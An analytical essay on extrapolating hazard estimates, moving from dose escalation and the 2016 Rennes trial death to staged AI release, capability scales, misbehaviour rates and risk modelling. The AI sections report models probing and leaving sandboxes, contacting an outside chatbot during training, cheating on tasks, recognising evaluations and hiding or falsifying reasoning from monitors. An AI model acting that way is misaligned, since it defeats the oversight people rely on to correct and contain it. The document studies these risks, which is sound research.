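The last row shows the effect of overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed in 1998. It rules out any dose that is too likely to be overly toxic, even if its average estimated toxicity looks acceptable. Suppose the investigators reject a dose when there is more than a 25% chance that its toxicity rate exceeds 33%. After two toxicities at dose 3, the most toxic curve, on which dose 3 has a toxicity rate of 40%, has a probability of 53%. The next cohort therefore goes back to dose 2.

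In the third row, the estimate of 26% at dose 5 comes from six people who took doses 1 and 2. It depends on the skeleton as heavily as the log-linear estimate at level 6 depends on the doubling. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* reports that the original method was not more widely accepted because a poor guess could expose patients to toxic doses. The safety rules reduce the damage a bad skeleton can do, because each cohort tests the curve one dose further on.

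*Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) replayed a real cancer drug trial with six different skeletons and with the 3 + 3 rule. All seven versions gave the same maximum tolerated dose, which is mildly reassuring about the choice of skeleton, although it comes from a single drug.

Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from a drug, so their trials don't aim for a dose that causes severe side effects in a quarter of participants. They usually follow a planned series of doses, and the investigators review the results before each increase.

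### The 2016 trial in Rennes

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The French firm Biotrial ran its first human trial, in Rennes. In January 2016, the health minister ordered an official inquiry after five volunteers were hospitalised, one in critical condition. That volunteer died soon afterwards. D'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquete sur des incidents graves*, set out the full sequence of doses.

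| Part of the trial | Doses | Volunteers | Serious adverse events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single dose | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg | 8 at each dose | None |
| Single dose, with and without food | 40 mg, taken twice, 20 days apart | 12 | None |
| Daily dose for ten days | 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg | 8 at each dose | None |
| Daily dose, stopped after six days | 50 mg | 8 | One death, four others with serious neurological problems |

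In each cohort of eight, six people took the drug and two took a placebo. The 50 mg cohort began on 6 January 2016. On the fifth day one volunteer became ill and went into hospital that evening. The next morning, Biotrial's staff gave the other seven their sixth dose without first asking the hospital how he was. They suspended dosing that afternoon. Over the following days the other five volunteers on the drug also went into hospital, one of them without symptoms, for observation.

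D'Autume and Duhamel concluded that the dose increases had broken no rule, but that choosing 50 mg was not cautious enough. The daily dose had doubled at each step up to 20 mg, then rose 2.5-fold to 50 mg. With a new drug, they would have expected the steps to become proportionally smaller as the dose rose. The drug also probably blocked its target enzyme completely at doses below 5 or 10 mg, so the higher doses mainly served to establish a safety margin.

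Bial based its argument for 50 mg a day on the results at 10 mg a day, where the drug had built up in the blood by a factor of about 1.7. If the same factor applied at 50 mg, the volunteers' exposure would be like that from a single dose of about 85 mg, and people had already taken 100 mg without notable side effects. This argument assumes that the factor stays constant over a fivefold increase in dose. Blood measurements from the 20 mg cohort would have been a closer check, but they were not available when Bial and Biotrial chose the next dose, and the protocol did not require them. Experts advising the French drug agency later said the drug might have accumulated to toxic levels from around 40 mg. Bial's experts disagreed, and the inquiry could not settle the question.

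The convex hull test would not have given a clear warning either. With daily dose and number of days as the covariates, the hull includes the straight line between two regimens volunteers had already taken, 100 mg for one day and 20 mg for ten days. That line crosses 50 mg at 6.6 days, so five or six days at 50 mg were inside the hull. With dose on a logarithmic scale, the line crosses 50 mg at 4.9 days, so the fifth day was just outside. On either scale, the data had a large gap, because nobody had taken more than 20 mg on consecutive days.

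Evidence from outside the trial was also mostly reassuring. According to RAPS, the drug agency's expert committee found that Bial had conducted the animal studies properly and that they showed no toxicity comparable to the accident. A later review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, points out that some animals died during the search for the highest tolerable dose, and that others were weak and uncoordinated at doses below the toxic level. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators eventually concluded that BIA 10-2474 had caused the injuries by acting on something other than FAAH. The safety record of other FAAH inhibitors was therefore a poor guide to the risk of this drug.

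The inquiry also criticised the stopping rules. The protocol required dose increases to stop if at least four of the eight volunteers had severe side effects of the same kind, although two of the eight were on placebo. It had no rule for responding to a single serious event or for when to stop dosing within a cohort. Bial and Biotrial did not tell the drug agency about the first case until 14 January, three days after they suspended dosing.

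The French government adopted all 19 of the inquiry's recommendations. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on first-in-human trials in 2017, and *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* links the revision to the accident. The new version came into force in February 2018 and also covers trials that combine several parts in one protocol, as the Rennes trial did. Under it, companies should justify the highest dose they plan to give, set stopping rules in advance, and review the data collected so far before each dose increase.

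### When small steps fail

Extending the range in steps works only if harm appears before the next step. Trials often give a new dose to one or two "sentinel" volunteers first. The Rennes trial did this only in its first cohort, where the sentinels were 24 hours ahead. The same lead at 50 mg would have achieved little, because even if the first volunteer to fall ill had been a sentinel, the others would have taken four doses by the evening the illness began. A lead of a week would have spared them if someone had acted on that illness. Likewise, in the invented record, a one-year test at level 4 cannot detect a fault that takes three years to develop.

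A threshold can also lie between two consecutive doses. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* suggests that BIA 10-2474 may have had one that the earlier data gave no reason to expect. Smaller steps limit how far past a threshold the first volunteers go, though they do not prevent a trial from crossing it. The first dose above the threshold can be up to 2.5 times the threshold with 2.5-fold steps, but at most 25% above it with 25% steps. Smaller steps also take longer. At two weeks a step, going from 0.25 to 100 mg takes about four months by doubling the dose (nine steps) and about a year by raising it 25% at a time (27 steps).

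Rare harms are harder to deal with because smaller steps do not reveal them. If a dose seriously harms one person in ten, there is a 53% chance that none of six volunteers will be harmed, and if it harms one in a hundred, the chance is 94%. The 95% upper limit on the risk after six people without harm is 39%, so such a result mainly shows that the dose does not injure most of those who take it. Investigators who raise the dose after every cohort without harm are relying on harm being either common or mild when it first appears.

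Researchers must also choose the first dose without human data from lower doses. In a 2006 London trial, the first dose of the antibody TGN1412 set off a violent immune reaction in healthy volunteers. That accident led to the first edition of the European guideline.

### Staged release of AI models

Some AI developers now follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the model trains without internet access. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this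 as a major change in risk. Public release then adds far more tasks and users, including some who want the model to do harm.

These stages increase a model's access and exposure while its capability stays roughly the same. In the invented record, this would mean running a few level 4 units in a closed room, then in the factory, and then selling them. Moving to level 5 means training a stronger model, and developers have much less control over the size of that step than a doctor who can choose 25 mg instead of 50. They choose the amount of computing power and the training method, and find out afterwards what the model can do.

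OpenAI's Astra model was a large step of this kind. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability and called it a significant advance on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on one public test of hacking skill, which shows only that its ability is above the top of the test's scale. OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed software flaws. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions before expanding access to more people working on defence.

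Developers can make the capability step smaller by training at a smaller scale first. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it studied smaller runs (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The smaller runs resemble a low-dose cohort, but predicting the large run from them is still extrapolation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of this kind. It admits that it is hard to make this documentation as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

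Delayed effects matter in staged AI release too. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in which the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier models had given up. It then posted its results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A short test would have missed this behaviour, just as the single doses in Rennes did not reveal what several days at 50 mg would do.

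OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use provides little exposure. If staff completed 100,000 sessions without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit would be 3 failures per 100,000 sessions. At that limit, there could still be 3,000 failures in 100 million sessions after a public release, even if the public used the model exactly as staff did.

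Software is easier to stop than a drug already in someone's body. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can halt the output of a research model within 35 seconds of an order. The order can take much longer to arrive. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A monitor also has to recognise the harm. Even a fast shutdown would come too late if a model left a security flaw in a company's code and nobody noticed for months.

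Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done, either. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. That leak was harmless. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep using them.

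## Judging hazard estimates for AI systems more capable than any deployed

An AI system more capable than any deployed one is above the observed capability range by definition, so it fails the convex hull test. Adding covariates doesn't change this, because a target that exceeds every data point on one covariate is outside the hull whatever its other values. Observing today's systems for longer doesn't change it either, since that adds exposure only at capability levels already in the record.

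The observed range rises quickly as developers release new models. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

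At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, which shortens follow-up at every level. If a security flaw takes a year to discover, the newest models by then have a horizon ten times longer than the level at which the flaw is counted. The highest level in service always has the shortest record, and that record leaves out failures that are slow to appear.

Models more capable than any released already exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who say that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. They say these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Because the sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

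Internal tests and staff use give a company's own analysts some exposure data above the public capability range, as any staged release does. Outside analysts don't have this data. Mills also describes a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. If companies did that, the public record would stop extending to more capable models while capability inside the companies kept rising. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

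### Capability has no natural unit

Unlike temperature and dose, capability has no agreed unit, and the choice of scale can change a hazard estimate as much as the choice of curve. Suppose levels 1, 2 and 3 of the invented record stood for time horizons of 3, 9 and 27 hours. Level 6 would then be 729 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, and models would reach it in about 17 months at the pace METR estimates.

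| Fit to the same 140 failures | Deviance | Hazard at level 6, per 1,000 unit-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line in levels | 1.5 | 16 |
| Log-linear in levels | 0 | 64 |
| Straight line in hours | 0.5 | 185 |
| Log-linear in hours | 2.3 | about 10¹⁶ |

All four pass the usual test of fit. Anyone would reject the last one, but the straight line in hours looks sensible, and it gives more than ten times the hazard of the straight line in levels.

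Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. They found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. If the hazard depends on ability, a slope estimated from models crossing this flat stretch will be too shallow for later models.

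A strong model's position on the scale is also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, mainly because the model could complete nearly all the tasks. Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though no variation of the analysis changes the doubling time by as much as 10%.

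In a hazard model that is log-linear in the logarithm of the horizon, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the target and the data together and leaves the estimate unchanged, but an error that grows with capability would change it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. Some of this may come from the step that converts a general capability index into METR horizons. But if the gap is real, a tenfold step on the benchmark scale corresponds to a smaller practical gain than it used to, and the hazard may rise less with each step.

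### Rates across models

Developers and testing firms publish rates of misbehaviour, which look like data for estimating a hazard curve. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with figures for how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

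| Test | Model | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going outside the sandbox, share of scenarios | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Cheating, share of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Capability does not explain the order. Mythos 5.2 is the successor to Mythos 5, yet it went outside the sandbox less than a tenth as often. In the cheating test, the three models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked strongest in November had the three lowest rates in the table. Fitting a log-linear curve to either set of rates would give a negative slope. On the sandbox curve, another step as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would lower the rate to about 0.25%, and a few more would make it negligible.

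Hardly anyone would accept that forecast, because more than capability changed between the models. Developers presumably trained the later ones to avoid this kind of behaviour. The rate depends on at least two covariates, capability (c) and the developer's safety measures (z). It may rise with c at any fixed z and still fall from one release to the next because z improved faster. Separating the two effects would require models that differ in only one covariate, and commercial releases seldom provide them. For a future model, both c and z are unknown.

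The number of independent observations is also much smaller than the number of sessions. All copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to fail in the same situations. A million sessions with one model can measure that model's rate very precisely, but they are only one observation of how rates vary between models. Google's two entries in the cheating table differ almost eightfold. An interval for an untested model has to include that variation, and more sessions with existing models will not reduce it.

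### From a test rate to a hazard rate

Neither test measures a hazard rate in the strict sense, since neither counts time. To get one, an analyst has to multiply:

h = λ × p

Here λ is the number of situations per unit-year in which the failure could happen, and p is the chance of failure in each. Tests estimate only p, and only for situations that testers designed to elicit the failure. If p is 3.1%, an agent that encounters a weak sandbox ten times a year has a hazard of 0.31 per year, while one that encounters a weak sandbox once a century has a hazard of 0.00031. The thousandfold difference comes from λ, which the tests do not measure. This rate may rise with capability, because a stronger model can find weak points that an earlier one would have missed.

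A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. To see how much this could matter, write the measured rate as a mixture:

r = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

where s is the share of cases with suspicion, r₁ the failure rate in those cases and r₀ the rate in the others. Deployment should resemble the second group more closely. If r is 3.1% and s is 96%, the most that r₀ can be is 3.1/4, or about 78%, which would mean that every failure happened in the few cases without suspicion. If suspicion never makes a model behave worse, r₀ is at least 3.1%. The two percentages come from different tests, so this range of 3.1% to 78% is an illustration and not an estimate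 for Mythos 5.2. Considering the possibility of a test also need not change what a model does. But the better models become at recognising tests, the weaker the upper bound gets.

Detection may also get worse. Some of Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Suppose the true hazards at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 8 per 1,000 unit-years, and monitors catch all failures at level 1, half at level 2 and a quarter at level 3. The recorded rate will be 2 per 1,000 unit-years at every level, and the fitted slope will be zero because detection falls as fast as the hazard rises.

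Several developers have disclosed incidents in which models under test acted against real systems outside the laboratory. These incidents show that the hazard is above zero, but they show little about its size unless the developer also reports how many sessions ran without an incident.

### Catastrophe as a function of technology

Some published models link a hazard to a level of technology or capability. The most explicit comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the hazard rate of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They start by letting the hazard h(A) be any positive, continuous function of the technology level A, which rises without limit.

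Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is exp(−X). A change of variable turns the sum over time into a sum over technology levels:

X = ∫ h(A_t) dt = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

where v(A) is the speed at which technology is growing when it reaches A. Faster growth makes v larger, so the world spends less time at each dangerous level and X falls. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain with or without the acceleration, unless a permanent acceleration is enough to make X finite. So in this model speeding up technology never raises the long-run risk, and that result holds for every shape of h.

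The result depends on the assumption that technology alone determines the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time instead of with technology, so faster growth can turn a future with some chance of survival into one with none. The effect of acceleration is also ambiguous if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Both possibilities seem relevant to AI, where capability could advance faster than safety research.

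To produce numbers, the paper needs a specific form, and it uses a power law:

h = c × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps rather than gives up for safety. In the main illustration, α is 1, β is 2, and c is chosen so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, matching a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The probability of survival from today onwards is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

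These figures are best read as an illustration, which is how Trammell and Aschenbrenner present them, because the record contains no failures from which to estimate α. With safety effort held fixed and today's hazard at 0.1% a year, technology at ten times the present level would have a hazard of 0.3% a year if α is 0.5, 1% if it is 1, and 3% if it is 1.5. The 65% also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which determines how much a richer society will give up for safety. They set the parameter for this at 1.5, a central estimate from the economics literature. If it is 1 or below, the model's probability of long-run survival is zero.

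An AI time horizon also can't replace A in the formula, because the two grow at very different rates. In the illustration, A grows by 2% a year and takes about 115 years to rise tenfold, while METR's measure of time horizon rises tenfold in one year.

### Curves of task failure

The best-measured failure curves for AI systems concern something less dramatic, which is failing to finish a task. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the time a human needs, which makes success a log-logistic function of task length t:

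S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where T is the 50% horizon. Toby Ord proposed a simpler form in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, then S(t) = 2^(−t/T), and the 50% horizon is a half-life. One motivation is that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. This form implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

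Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later gave up the constant hazard. Another analyst had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

and found κ below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, which implies a hazard that falls as the task goes on. For humans κ was about 0.37. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the data do not really favour either. The table compares all three forms at the same 50% horizon, with κ at 0.6 and β at 0.83, which gives the last two curves the same slope at that point.

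| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the last row is a task of 270 hours, almost seven weeks of full-time work. The chance of success on that task is more than a hundred times higher under one form than under another. The curves also differ for very short tasks. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull fit is a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, and calls horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

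Which curve is the cautious choice depends on the task. For someone relying on an agent for seven weeks of bookkeeping, it is the constant-hazard curve, which predicts that the agent is more likely to fail. If the task is a cyberattack, failure is the good outcome, so the cautious choice is the log-logistic curve, which gives the attack a higher chance of success.

The shape of the curve is also weaker evidence about what happens within a task than it seems. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour. After three hours, the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks and nearly all the remaining runs are on easy ones, so the average has dropped to 0.16 even though the hazard within each task hasn't changed.

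Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how far this ambiguity goes. Let each task have a difficulty Z that multiplies its hazard, so that the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the true shape within a task. Zhao shows that a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 across tasks is compatible with every k from 0.6 upwards, given a suitable spread of difficulties. The hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising, and the curve would look the same.

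Running each task more than once gives more information. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

which is the chance that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Comparing the two curves therefore reveals k. For four runs the factor is 4^(1/k), which equals 4 under a constant hazard. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for four successes out of four was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. In Zhao's model that makes k about 1.6, a hazard that rises as the task goes on, from data whose Weibull fits had suggested the opposite.

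Even this assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data are not enough to test in general. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, keeping the first 24 calculations identical in chains of 24 and 48 steps. In the first experiment, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse by 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, so the size of the effect on METR's tasks is unknown, but the assumption can't be taken for granted.

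These curves all describe existing models, so using one for a stronger model means extrapolating along capability as well as task length. Ord observes that κ has changed little as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard at every task length. That is some reason to keep κ fixed for the next model, but not a strong reason to keep it fixed for a model several steps ahead.

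### From benchmark scores to harm

Other researchers build the hazard out of a chain of events. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as two linked jobs: setting out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. In the simplest version, the functional form is a product:

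harmful events per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where N is the number of attempts per year and each p is the chance of getting through one step, given success at the steps before it. A benchmark score might inform one or two of these probabilities. Touzet and colleagues stress that such scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output. They complain that most published risk estimates stop at measuring capabilities, leaving out such things as who would attack, what target they would choose, and how the harm would come about.

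The link from benchmark score to probability is the weak part of these estimates. Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk among the work still to be done. Until then, experts supply the link, and their answers determine its shape above the highest tested score. Benchmarks also have a maximum score, which OpenAI's Astra reached on one hacking test, and beyond that point the score can't reflect further gains in capability.

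When several steps each become more likely as capability rises, the product of their probabilities rises faster than the probability of any one step. If each additional capability level multiplies the probability of passing each of four steps by 1.5, the product rises about fivefold per level. Over three levels it rises about 130-fold, unless one of the probabilities reaches 1 first. Experts who cap the increase for each step at a factor of 1.5 per level are therefore allowing the product to rise by a factor of up to about 5 per level, perhaps without noticing.

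Dependence between the steps matters just as much. If four steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 1 in 10,000. If a single ability decides all four, so that a model which passes the first passes the rest, the chance is 1 in 10. Such dependence seems a realistic worry for general-purpose models, and Touzet and colleagues criticise existing estimates for neglecting it.

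*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace pathways to harm. They then place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The bands are sensible because nobody can justify a second significant figure, but the uncertainty still compounds. If an assessor used a tenfold band for each of four steps, the product could range over a factor of 10,000.

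Engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, but as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, an AI system can fail in ways nobody listed. Even if every probability is right, the total over the listed pathways is therefore only a lower bound on the hazard. The hazard from unlisted pathways probably grows with the system's capability.

### Should such numbers inform policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, but extinction from AI has no reference class, which is close to saying that coverage fails. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts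 and none large enough to end civilisation, but they can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because physics connects size, energy and frequency. AI has no such theory. The third is to use personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

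Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart by a standard score would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far too many to be practical for catastrophes.

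Forecasts of capability are easier to score than forecasts of harm. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues gave a figure of up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's January forecast, although the tasks had changed. For the hazard at a given horizon, there is no comparable pair of forecast and later measurement.

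Risk modellers reply that assessors who refuse to estimate a hazard still make assumptions about it. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current safety assessments already depend on beliefs about how systems and safeguards behave, and that nobody can check how far the conclusions hold because assessors often leave those beliefs unwritten. Touzet and colleagues add that a scenario without an estimate cannot help anyone weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. They reviewed five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that regulators and companies combine probabilities with firm requirements for the worst events. They want the same for AI, but accept that such requirements are out of reach as long as nobody can prove how a model will behave.

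The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a single probability of extinction based on intuition, not to forecasting as research or to companies using it. The modellers want estimates for separate pathways, and some steps in those pathways have data, such as a measured success rate on a defined attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to steps that depend on a system nobody has built, because writing down an assumption lets other people criticise it but doesn't make it true.

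Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts the release of open models burdens particular people and, to act legitimately, owes them reasons they can examine. A single figure based on a forecaster's judgement doesn't provide such reasons. An interval stated with its assumptions does better, because someone who rejects it can identify the assumption they disagree with and work out what follows without it. The same standard should apply to a government that permits a release because it considers the hazard low.

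### What to ask of any such figure

Suppose a company announces that its next model, which is far more capable than any deployed, will cause 0.5 serious incidents per 1,000 unit-years. The meaning of this figure depends first on the unit. If a unit is one running copy and the company runs ten million of them, the figure means about 5,000 incidents a year. If a unit is the model as a whole, it means one incident in 2,000 years. The company also needs to define "serious" and specify how it finds incidents, since a company that relies on its models' own accounts of their work will count fewer.

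A reader should ask for the highest capability level with real exposure, how much exposure there was, and how far above that level the new model is on more than one scale. If the hazard estimate comes from a test result, the company should explain how it converted a share of scenarios into a rate over time, and report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

The company should name the curve it used, such as log-linear, a power law or a product of steps, and report what the next-best curve gives at the same target. If the record contains no failures, the estimate must depend on an upper limit on the slope that comes from outside the record, and the company should state that limit and the evidence for it. It should also say which safeguards the estimate assumes and whether anyone has tested them on a model this capable.

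Finally, the company should say in advance what result would count against its estimate. At 0.5 incidents per 1,000 unit-years, it should expect about five in the first 10,000. If that rate is right and incidents are independent, the chance of twelve or more is less than 1%. A company that believes its estimate can therefore commit to withdrawing the model at twelve incidents, or much sooner if a single incident could be catastrophic.
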